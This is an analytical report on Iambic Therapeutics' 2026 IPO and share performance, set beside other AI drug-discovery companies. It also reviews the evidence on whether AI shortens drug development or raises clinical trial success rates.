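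Recursion's share price fell partly because the company kept issuing shares, both to pay for research and to buy Exscientia. By late 2025 it had about three times as many shares as just after its IPO. The company was worth about $3 billion at the IPO price and would be worth roughly $2 billion at $4 a share, a drop of about a third, while each share lost more than three quarters of its value. Iambic's shareholders face the same risk, since the company will probably have to sell more shares before its trials finish.

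Exscientia, a British company that used AI to design small molecules, listed in October 2021 at $22 a share and raised $305 million, plus $160 million in a simultaneous private share sale. Its shares had fallen about 80% when it agreed in August 2024 to sell itself to Recursion. The XBI fell by about a quarter over the same period. If Exscientia had kept pace with the fund, its shares would have been worth about $16.50 instead of $4.40, so falling biotech prices account for roughly a third of the loss.

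Exscientia itself caused most of the rest. Its partner Sumitomo stopped work on DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after phase 1. In October 2023 Exscientia gave up on its cancer drug EXS-21546 during an early trial because it doubted it could find a safe and effective dose. Four months later the board dismissed the chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, over relationships with employees, which had nothing to do with the technology.

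BenevolentAI, based in London, is the clearest example of an AI drug company whose drug failed. It used AI mainly to choose which proteins to target. In April 2022 it joined the Amsterdam exchange by merging with a listed shell company, at a valuation of about €1.5 billion. A year later, its eczema cream, BEN-2293, did no better than a placebo at reducing itching or inflammation in a phase 2 trial. The shares plunged, and within weeks the company announced plans to cut about half of its staff. By the time it left the exchange in March 2025, its shares had lost nearly all their value. Biotech share prices were roughly level over those three years, so the wider market doesn't explain the collapse.

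### The 2026 market for new biotech shares

Iambic listed in a much better year than 2022 or 2023, when few drug companies could go public. On 6 February, Carey (2026) reported in *More biopharma IPOs* that Agomab had raised $200 million and Spyglass $150 million in the year's fourth and fifth US biopharma listings, a rate of about one a week. By early October there had been more than 20, an average of about one a fortnight, and pharmaphorum described the first half of the year as particularly buoyant.

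The largest came in spring and early summer. Kailera Therapeutics set a record for a biopharma IPO in April, and Parabilis Medicines, a cancer company, broke it less than two months later by raising $670 million. The total could reach $770 million if the banks used their option on 5 million more shares, according to Boggs (2026), in *Parabilis takes top spot, pricing largest biopharma IPO at $670M*. (The article gives the size of the offering as 3.5 million shares at $20, which must be a misprint for 33.5 million.)

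By autumn, some offerings were much smaller. In the week Iambic announced its price range, Retension Pharma, which is developing a drug for high blood pressure, set out to raise about $40 million. Iambic's $150 million equaled what Spyglass raised in February and was 22% of what Parabilis raised in June.

The amount a company raises is only a rough measure of investors' enthusiasm, because it also depends on how much money the company needs and how large a stake its owners are willing to sell. A comparison with other AI drug companies is more useful if it includes how far along their drugs were in development.

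| Company | IPO | Money raised | Most advanced drug at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | April 2021 | $436M | Ready for phase 2 |
| Exscientia | October 2021 | $305M | Phase 1 |
| Insilico Medicine | December 2025 | about $293M | Phase 2 |
| Generate:Biomedicines | February 2026 | about $400M | Phase 3 |
| Iambic | October 2026 | $150M | Phase 1 |

Insilico listed in Hong Kong at HK$24.05 a share, and its shares rose by about a quarter on the first day. Generate, a Massachusetts company that uses AI to design antibodies and other proteins, was already running phase 3 trials of an asthma drug.

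In the three recent offerings, companies with more advanced drugs raised more money. The 2021 offerings don't fit that pattern. Exscientia, with drugs in phase 1, raised twice as much as Iambic did at the same stage, and Recursion, with no drug in phase 3, raised more than Generate, which had one. Investors now seem to pay less for the technology alone than they did in 2021, though three recent offerings are too few to prove it.

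### Iambic's first four weeks of trading

Iambic's shares started well, reaching about $24.50 by midday in New York on Friday 16 October 2026. *AI in drug discovery and development*, published by pharmaphorum that day, put them at a little over $18, up 13% on the offering price, but that figure probably came from earlier trading.

The shares later lost this gain. *Iambic Therapeutics (NASDAQ:IAM) Stock Rated Buy in New Coverage at Citigroup* (Johansen, 2026) gives a price of $15.39 on Monday 9 November, which was 4% below the offering price and 37% below the level of 16 October. The shares had been much lower between those dates.

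| | Share price | Change from $16 | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering, 14 October | $16.00 | – | $758M |
| Midday, 16 October | $24.50 | +53% | $1,161M |
| Highest price to 9 November | $25.00 | +56% | $1,185M |
| Lowest price to 9 November | $9.60 | −40% | $455M |
| 9 November | $15.39 | −4% | $729M |

The market values are based on 47.4 million shares throughout. They would be about 3% higher from mid-October onwards if the banks used their option to buy more shares.

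The cause of the drop to $9.60 is unclear. The figure comes from MarketBeat, a stock data service, and a single trade at an unusual price can set a low. If the figure is correct, the difference between the highest and lowest prices equals $730 million of market value, almost as much as the company was worth at the offering price.

Some of the decline reflected a falling market. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the same exchange, stood at 29,947 in mid-October, according to 24/7 Wall St. It was at about 27,850 on 9 November, even after rising 3.2% that day, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Iambic Therapeutics Incorporation Aktie (IAM)*, a German stock page. That is a fall of 7% in under four weeks. People who bought Iambic in the IPO did slightly better than the index. For those who bought at $24.50, the market's fall accounts for only a small part of a 37% loss. The Nasdaq 100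 is also a rough comparison for Iambic, because technology companies dominate it and few of its members develop drugs.

### What the rise to $24.50 cost Iambic

Two days after the offering, buyers were paying $8.50 a share more than the offering price:

9.375 million × $8.50 ≈ $80 million

Bankers call this "money left on the table". Iambic's older shareholders gave up more of the company than they would have at the higher price, though Iambic lost no cash. At $24.50, Iambic could have raised the same $150 million by selling about 6.1 million shares, and the new investors would have owned about 14% of the company instead of 20%.

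The $80 million was a paper gain for the investors who received shares in the offering. If ARK and Duquesne bought the full $60 million they had indicated, their part of the gain was $32 million. The total gain is nearly eight times the $10.5 million that the banks would have earned at the customary fee. Banks have some reason to set a low price, because it pleases the funds that regularly buy IPO shares from them. US IPOs have typically risen by somewhat under 20% on their first day, so a rise of 53% in two days is large.

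By 9 November the share price had fallen to $15.39, and the shares sold in the offering were worth about $6 million less than investors had paid Iambic for them. The banks' offering price of $16 looks about right compared with that price, though far too low compared with the price on 16 October.

### Why a shortage of shares exaggerates price changes

If ARK and Duquesne bought all the shares they had indicated interest in and kept them, only about 5.6 million shares are free to trade until pre-IPO shareholders can sell in April 2027. Iambic director Evan Lockwood Rachlin bought 718,750 of those, leaving about 4.9 million, or 10% of the company.

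Insider Monkey's *Iambic Therapeutics Inc. (IAM)* lists several funds run by Catalio Capital Management, an early backer, as large shareholders in October 2026. In US insider filings, a large shareholder is usually one that holds more than 10% of the stock. None of these older shares could ease the shortage of stock.

If funds that got fewer shares than they wanted in the offering had tried to buy another $40 million of stock at $16, they would have needed 2.5 million shares. That is 5% of Iambic's shares but half of those free to trade. Most owners of the tradable shares had bought days earlier and did not want to sell at the price they had just paid, so the funds would have had to bid much higher. If all 47.4 million shares had been free to trade, the same orders would probably have moved the price far less.

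Market value is calculated by applying the latest share price to every share, including those that holders cannot sell. The $8.50 rise in the share price added about $400 million to Iambic's market value, though the money that changed hands may have been a fraction of that. On 9 November, wallstreetONLINE showed a trading volume of about 569,000 shares, or about 1% of the company, worth roughly $9 million at that day's price. The whole company was valued at $729 million at that price.

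Pessimists also have trouble acting on their views when shares are scarce. An investor who expects a price to fall can borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less, but few people have Iambic shares to lend. In the first days of trading, the price may therefore reflect the most optimistic buyers more than the average opinion. Later, if a fund wants to sell and finds few buyers, the price can fall by as much as the early scarcity raised it. That may be why the price fell to $9.60.

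Once shareholders from before the IPO can sell, the share price should better reflect what investors in general think Iambic is worth. It could also fall if early backers decide to sell.

### Buy ratings and a director's purchase

On 9 November, Citigroup and Bank of America both advised clients to buy the shares. Citigroup set a price target of $22 and Bank of America $30. Jones (2026), in *Iambic Therapeutics (NASDAQ:IAM) Research Coverage Started at Bank of America*, reported that four analysts had by then rated the stock a buy, with an average target of $27.25. That average was 77% above the share price that day.

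The ratings are weak evidence that the shares were cheap. Citigroup and Bank of America's investment bank had both led the offering, and banks rarely begin coverage with a negative rating on a stock they have just sold to clients. By custom, their analysts wait 25 days after an IPO before publishing anything. That period ended on 9 November for Iambic, counting from the first day of trading. J.P. Morgan and Jefferies, the other two lead banks, probably issued the remaining two ratings, whose price targets must average $28.50.

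The gap between the two known price targets is more informative than the ratings. The lower target, $22 a share, would value Iambic at about $1.04 billion, and the higher, $30, at about $1.42 billion. Both banks had studied the company closely in order to sell its shares, yet their valuations differed by almost $400 million. Wall Street Zen, a stock-rating website that had no part in selling the shares, had raised its rating of Iambic only to "hold" two days earlier.

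Johansen also listed Rachlin's purchase under insider buying. Investors often treat a director's purchase as a good sign, because directors know more than outsiders. But Rachlin paid $16 a share on 16 October, when the market price was about $24.50, so he must have bought in the offering itself, at a price he had agreed to before trading began. On paper, he was $6 million ahead on the day he paid. The $11.5 million purchase raised his holding by 38%, to about 2.6 million shares, so it is still evidence that he thought Iambic was worth $16 a share, but it doesn't show that he would have paid more.

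### Did investors buy AI or a cancer drug?

Bell interviewed Iambic's chief executive, Tom Miller, on the second day of trading and wrote that the company believes it will "chart a different course" from Exscientia and Recursion. It is unclear whether investors shared that belief. They might have regained confidence in AI drug companies as a group, or they might have treated Iambic as an ordinary cancer company and paid for IAM1363, a drug with early results in patients.

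Iambic itself stressed its AI, and it probably timed the AbbVie alliance and the new version of its platform to help sell the shares. Private investors have also put many billions of dollars into young AI drug companies, according to Wu. In the week of the offering, AstraZeneca agreed to pay the AI company insitro $40 million upfront to look for new targets in liver and heart disease, with up to $1.46 billion more if the work succeeds. Large drug companies clearly still want access to AI, but AstraZeneca was buying research, and the upfront payment is under 3% of the possible total. Shares in AI drug companies can do badly even when demand for their research is strong.

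The jump to $24.50 also fits the AI explanation fairly well. IAM1363's first patient results had been public for a year, so they weren't news that week. The IPO did give investors who wanted an AI drug company a new one to buy. NVIDIA's investment in Recursion had set off a similar jump in that company's shares in 2023. But the shortage of tradable Iambic shares could have caused much of the rise whatever the buyers' reasons, and the shares had lost most of that gain by 9 November.

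Recursion's share price is better evidence, and it suggests instead that any new confidence in AI drug companies was selective. Recursion is the best-known of these companies, so it should have benefited if investors had regained confidence in the whole group, but its shares were still under $4 on the day Iambic's passed $24. The comparison is imperfect because Recursion's failed drugs and much larger number of shares also hold down its price.

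The offering was also unspectacular before trading began. *Iambic goes public with $150M IPO to accelerate clinical development* (Waldron, 2026) described it as "dead on target", but investors had by then paid record sums for other drug companies. Parabilis raised more than four times as much without selling itself mainly as an AI company. One of its backers, the venture firm GV, stressed Parabilis's growing clinical evidence in *Drugging the Undruggable*. GV has an interest in praising Parabilis, but its emphasis on clinical evidence suggests that it thought such evidence would impress investors in 2026.

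At $16 a share, Iambic was worth $758 million, including perhaps $190 million to $220 million of cash, which leaves about $550 million for everything else. One way to check the price is to assume that all $550 million was for IAM1363 and divide it by the drug's chance of approval. The result is what the drug would have to be worth if it succeeded, in today's money and after subtracting the cost of its remaining trials.

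| Chance of approval | Value needed if IAM1363 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5.3% (average for a cancer drug entering phase 1) | $10.4 billion |
| 15% | $3.7 billion |
| 25% | $2.2 billion |

At average odds, IAM1363 would have to be worth more than the $8.7 billion AbbVie paid for all of Cerevel. Investors must have assumed better odds, or paid for something besides IAM1363. Better odds are easy to justify without AI. HER2 is a proven target, and the drug has shrunk tumours in some patients, which many drugs that enter phase 1 never do. A 15% chance and a value of a few billion dollars would be optimistic but not absurd for a cancer pill. The two other drugs and the partnerships must also account for part of the $550 million, so IAM1363 or the AI platform has to account for less.

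Investors seem to have valued Iambic more as a small cancer company with one promising drug than as an AI company. The two are hard to separate completely, since investors who trust the AI models will also expect more from the drugs they helped to design. Future share price moves should make this clearer. If the shares respond strongly to results for IAM1363, or to news about rival HER2 pills such as zongertinib, investors are valuing the drug. If the shares rise and fall with those of Recursion, Insilico and Generate on days without trial news, investors are treating Iambic as one of a group of AI companies.

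## Does AI make drug development faster or more successful?

Companies that design drugs with AI say it shortens the search for a molecule, produces better molecules that fail less often in patients, and can shorten or improve human trials. The evidence is fairly good for faster searches, mixed for better molecules, and limited for shorter or better trials.

Iambic's chief executive, Tom Miller, has broadened his claims over time. In September 2024, Iambic quoted him calling its pace "a transformative shift in traditional timelines". A year later, he said the first patient results for IAM1363 validated the platform's ability to turn model predictions into clinical benefit. In an Iambic release in May 2026, he predicted that "molecular superintelligence", which he defined as advanced AI joined to automated, high-throughput experiments, would transform drug discovery. He therefore expects AI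 to direct a growing number of experiments rather than replace them. He also promised "repeatable success", which is the hardest of these claims to support because Iambic has patient results for only one drug.

### IAM1363's two years

In an October 2025 release, Iambic wrote both that it had brought IAM1363 to the clinic in under two years and that it had taken "just two years". The period ends when the trial began, and Iambic (2024) announced the first patient's dose on 27 March of that year, so the period must start in about spring 2022.

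The starting point of the two-year count is less clear. Iambic calls it "program start" or "program launch" but defines neither term. BioCentury described the two years as "chemistry-to-clinic", which suggests that the count begins when chemists started work on molecules. Iambic had been setting up its laboratories since summer 2021, so it may have done exploratory work on HER2 before the count began. The count also leaves out the decades in which other scientists established HER2 as a target.

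The time saved depends on what the two years are compared with. Iambic says the average time from programme launch to phase 1 is about six years, but gives no source. Paul and colleagues estimate five and a half years from the choice of a target, including about a year to find the first molecules that bind to it. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* gives a range of three to six years.

A drug then takes 10.5 years on average to get from phase 1 to approval. Adding Paul and colleagues' figure of 5.5 years for the work before phase 1 gives a total of 16 years. If the work before phase 1 takes two years instead, the total is 12.5 years, which is 3.5 years or 22% less.

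| Usual time to phase 1 | Basis | Time saved | Share of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Iambic | 4 years | 24% |
| 5.5 years | Paul and colleagues, from choosing the target | 3.5 years | 22% |
| 4.5 years | Paul and colleagues, from the first binding molecules | 2.5 years | 17% |
| 3 years | Low end of the range in *AI in Drug Discovery* | 1 year | 7% |

The shares would be slightly smaller for cancer drugs, whose three trial phases alone average 10.8 years, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

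To an investor who wants a 10% annual return, income that arrives three and a half years earlier is worth about 40% more today. But IAM1363 has already spent longer in phase 1 than Iambic took to design it, and Iambic plans to start the registrational trial in 2027, about three years after the first dose.

One programme is also a small sample, and companies tend to publicise their fastest ones. Iambic's CDK2/4 inhibitor has already taken more than three years, so two years is not yet the company's normal pace.

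Other companies include different stages when they measure development time. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to discover its lung drug rentosertib, compared with a typical four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The 18 months include finding the target, which Iambic's two years do not. They end once chemists have refined the molecule, before the animal safety studies that Iambic's figure includes.

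The evidence that machine learning can narrow a search is more direct. Chemists can calculate how strongly a molecule binds by simulating the physics in detail, but comparing two molecules takes several to tens of hours on a graphics processor. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a test on a series of 10,000 related compounds, for which the full set of calculations would have taken about 80,000 processor-hours. A model that learned from each batch and chose the next one found about three quarters of the 100 best compounds after calculations on 6% of the series. This cut the computing cost from roughly $160,000 to under $10,000. The saving in laboratory time is harder to measure, because chemists still have to make and test the molecules.

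### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known count in 2024. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies founded around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. Few had finished a trial phase. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts, shown here beside BIO's industry averages for 2011 to 2020.

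| | AI drugs that succeeded | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 29% |

The phase 1 result is unlikely to be due to luck. Other estimates of the usual phase 1 success rate run from 40% to 65%, and even at 65%, the chance of 21 or more successes in 24 would be only about 1%.

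Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI improves phase 2 success rates. Most commentators call the 40% result ordinary because they take the usual rate to be about 40%. The result is higher than BIO's figure of 29%, but ten drugs with a true success rate of 29% would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. Researchers would need roughly 140 phase 2 results to tell 40% from 29% reliably.

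The sample has other faults. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own disclosures, and companies announce successes more readily than failures. Only about a third of the 75 drugs had a phase 1 result, and those that finished early may not be typical.

A newer count addresses some of these problems. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a large clinical trials contractor, had checked that each AI-enabled programme involved AI. In the most recent three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in phase 1, well above the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in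 phase 2, and too few drugs had completed phase 3 to compare.

Even if the only advantage is in phase 1, it could lead to more approved drugs. With a 75% success rate in phase 1 and BIO's averages after that, the chance of approval is

0.75 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 11%

compared with 7.9% for the average programme. This assumes that the extra drugs that pass phase 1 are as good as the rest. Equal phase 2 rates support that assumption, because if AI were only helping weak drugs through phase 1, more of them would fail in phase 2.

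Roland described the group as relatively small and found no change in success rates across the industry. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concluded that AI-discovered drugs move through trials at rates similar to those of other drugs. Larger samples are coming. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), an analysis presented at the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2026 meeting counted 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1, though that does not mean they succeeded in it.

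### Rentosertib, where AI chose the target and the molecule

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Insilico's software analysed data from patients' tissue and picked TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had established as a target for the disease. A generative model then proposed molecules to block it. Trials of the drug therefore test both AI's choice of target and the molecule it proposed.

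In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 21 sites in China took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. *Redefining drug discovery* describes the drug as well tolerated, with an effect that grew with the dose.

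This is the best clinical evidence so far for a drug whose target and molecule were both found using AI. But each group had so few patients that the confidence intervals for the two averages overlap, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. An earlier lung fibrosis drug, pamrevlumab, an antibody not billed as AI-designed, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a phase 2 trial of about 100 patients, then failed in phase 3 in 2023. Insilico plans a phase 3 trial of rentosertib, which will be a much stronger test.

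### Zasocitinib, a better molecule for a known target

Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib has far more clinical data. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays signals from the immune messenger IL-23. Takeda compared it directly with deucravacitinib (Sotyktu), a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same enzyme and was already on the market. That comparison is a good test of whether computation can produce a better molecule. Because its target was already known, zasocitinib offers no evidence that AI can find new biology.

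In that phase 3 trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on the older pill, deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to zasocitinib's selectivity for TYK2 and its longer blocking of IL-23.

The result is consistent with Takeda's other trials. In one with 1,108 participants, zasocitinib beat both a placebo and apremilast, an older psoriasis pill, and about 30% of patients taking it had clear skin by week 16. RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* reports that the drug is more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for related enzymes. Zasocitinib may be riskier, however. AJMC (2026) reported serious adverse events in 3% of patients on zasocitinib, compared with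 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on placebo. Takeda saw no new safety concern in those figures.

The trial is strong evidence that zasocitinib is the better molecule, but weaker evidence that AI made it better. The biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with Schrödinger's software, which relies mainly on physics calculations like those described above and uses machine learning in a supporting role. Nimbus's chemists could also learn from deucravacitinib, as the designers of a second drug usually can.

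Neither rentosertib nor zasocitinib is on the US market. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) found that the FDA had approved no AI-discovered or AI-designed drug by mid-October. The FDA's decision on zasocitinib is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the FDA approves it, some companies will probably call it the first approved AI-designed drug. The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so there will be no official ruling on that claim.

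### What the failures have in common

Recursion's REC-994, a drug for leaking blood vessels in the brain, failed on efficacy after a phase 2 trial in which 62 patients took one of two doses or a placebo for a year. REC-994 is an old compound that AI did not design. Researchers found its new use by photographing diseased cells treated with known compounds and using AI software to identify which cells looked healthier.

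BenevolentAI's eczema cream failed in a similar way. It blocked three enzymes that cancer drugs already target, and the company's software had found that the enzymes also play a role in itching and inflammation (MedCity News, 2023).

In both cases, AI had proposed how the drug would treat the disease, and either the idea was wrong or the effect was too weak to matter. Zasocitinib succeeded using a mechanism that other scientists had already worked out. So far, AI has a better clinical record at designing molecules than at choosing what they should do, but a handful of drugs is too few to establish a rule. Rentosertib may become an exception.

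A molecule designed with good tools can still be unsafe. Schrödinger, whose software helped produce zasocitinib, also designed a blood cancer drug, SGR-2921, and stopped the drug's phase 1 trial after two patients died, according to IntuitionLabs.

Some companies dispute what counts as failure. Exscientia stopped its cancer drug EXS-21546 before the trial had produced results, and told MedCity News that the decision was based on data and freed money for drugs with better prospects. This defence is partly reasonable, because stopping early is cheaper than failing in phase 3, but a company that chose its drugs well would have fewer to stop. If analysts leave such drugs out of their counts, success rates will look better than they are.

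### Familiar targets, missing controls and a loose label

Sceptics argue that AI companies' drugs pass phase 1 because the companies choose easy problems. *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, an earlier study by Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues, found that more than 60% of the targets AI companies had disclosed were enzymes such as kinases or belonged to other well-known groups. Chemists know a lot about which molecules are safe against such targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that this knowledge, rather than AI, could explain the high phase 1 success rate.

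Familiar targets should help in phase 2 as well, because researchers often already know that blocking them benefits patients. If AI companies choose such targets more often than their rivals and still have only an ordinary phase 2 success rate, their record is a little worse than it looks. Nobody has published the comparison of success rates by type of target that would settle this.

The companies can reply that a proven target is a sensible choice for a firm whose strength is chemistry, and zasocitinib is evidence for this. The reply is weaker as a defence of the larger claim that AI opens up targets nobody could reach before. The most striking recent success against such a target is daraxonrasib, a pill for pancreatic cancer that blocks RAS, the protein family that includes KRAS. In its phase 3 trial, patients taking it lived a median of 13.2 months, compared with 6.6 on the alternative,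 and the FDA approved it in August 2026. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* credits experiments and structural work, supported by conventional computation, with opening up such targets. The drug's maker, Revolution Medicines, has since obtained access to Iambic's NeuralPLexer, so it evidently thinks AI can help with the next targets.

The lack of a control group is a more serious objection. To isolate the effect of AI, equally good teams would have to work on the same targets with the same money, some with AI and some without, and no company has an incentive to pay for that. IQVIA's comparison with similar companies is the nearest substitute. It rules out the possibility that small companies as a whole do better in phase 1, but AI companies may still differ from their peers in funding, staff and choice of disease.

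Sceptics also complain, rightly, that "AI-discovered" can mean almost anything. Jayatunga and colleagues' 75 drugs included vaccines, large biological drugs and old drugs with new uses. In some cases a company had used AI only to find a starting molecule, and in others for nearly the whole process. A success rate for such a mixture is weak evidence about any one method. IQVIA's checks make the label more reliable but not much narrower. In most of the programmes IQVIA included, companies used AI to help design a molecule for a known target, as Iambic did with IAM1363. AI found both the target and the molecule in only a handful.

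### Can AI speed up the trials?

ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, argues that AI is most needed in clinical trials and has achieved least there. It estimates that bringing one drug to market costs roughly $2.6 billion, most of which is spent on clinical trials, including failed ones.

In its report on 2024, the IQVIA Institute called recruitment the largest opportunity to shorten trials. Many patients never hear of trials they could join, and eligibility rules that may be stricter than necessary exclude others.

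Studies of past records suggest software can help with both problems. In *Nature* in 2021, Liu and colleagues used a program called Trial Pathfinder to simulate lung cancer trials with the records of about 61,000 patients. Dropping entry rules that had little effect on the results would have more than doubled the number of eligible patients on average. In 2024, Jin and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health tested TrialGPT, which uses a language model to compare a patient's notes with a trial's entry rules. It cut the time staff spent on screening by about 43%. Neither study included a new trial, so they don't show whether the software makes trials finish sooner or produce clearer results.

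There is less evidence on whether AI improves the choice of doses and trial sites. Iambic's Enchant model predicts how long a drug stays in the blood, which could in principle let doctors start nearer the effective dose and test fewer doses. Iambic has not reported either result. Software can also use hospitals' past performance to predict which ones will recruit patients well, but a hospital's record with one disease may be a poor guide to how well it will recruit for another.

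Any gains from AI have yet to show up in industry figures. Trials took longer in 2025, and the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute. Cancer trials recruited faster, but they also made up a larger share of all trials, which cancelled out the gain.

Patients have to take a drug long enough for doctors to see what it does, however good the software becomes. Suppose a trial needs 300 patients, and each of 50 hospitals recruits one every two months. Recruitment then takes 12 months. If doctors follow the last patient for another year, the trial lasts 24 months.

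| Recruitment | Follow-up of the last patient | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 6 months (twice as fast) | 12 months | 18 months |
| Immediate | 12 months | 12 months |

If recruitment takes half of a trial's total time, doubling its speed shortens the trial by a quarter, and even instant recruitment would only halve it. The follow-up needed varies between diseases. Psoriasis can clear in 16 weeks, whereas a trial in early breast cancer may need three years or more to show that fewer tumours return. Many cancer trials end only after a set number of patients have relapsed or died, so the better the drug works, the longer researchers may have to wait. For a drug that people will take for years, regulators also generally want safety data from at least 100 patients who have used it for a full year.

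Trials can produce results sooner if they measure something that changes before survival data are available, such as tumour size. Accelerated approval is based on such early measures. AI could help by reading scans more consistently or by finding new early signs that predict survival, though researchers would first need long trials to confirm that any such sign does predict it.

The time between trials is easier to shorten than the trials themselves, because it doesn't involve waiting for patients' outcomes. Companies spend this time analysing results, raising money and negotiating with hospitals and regulators. The FDA's review takes about 1.3 years on average, and Roland notes that regulators in the United States and Japan are also adopting AI.

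Better drugs would make more difference than faster trials. Szalay, writing for the OECD, argues that AI is likely to help by supplying drugs that fail less often in trials, rather than by eliminating trials. If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate for cancer drugs from 24.6% to 49.2%, the share of programmes that end in approval would rise from about one in 19 to about two in 19. Companies would then run about half as many phase 1 trials for each approved drug, even if each trial took just as long.
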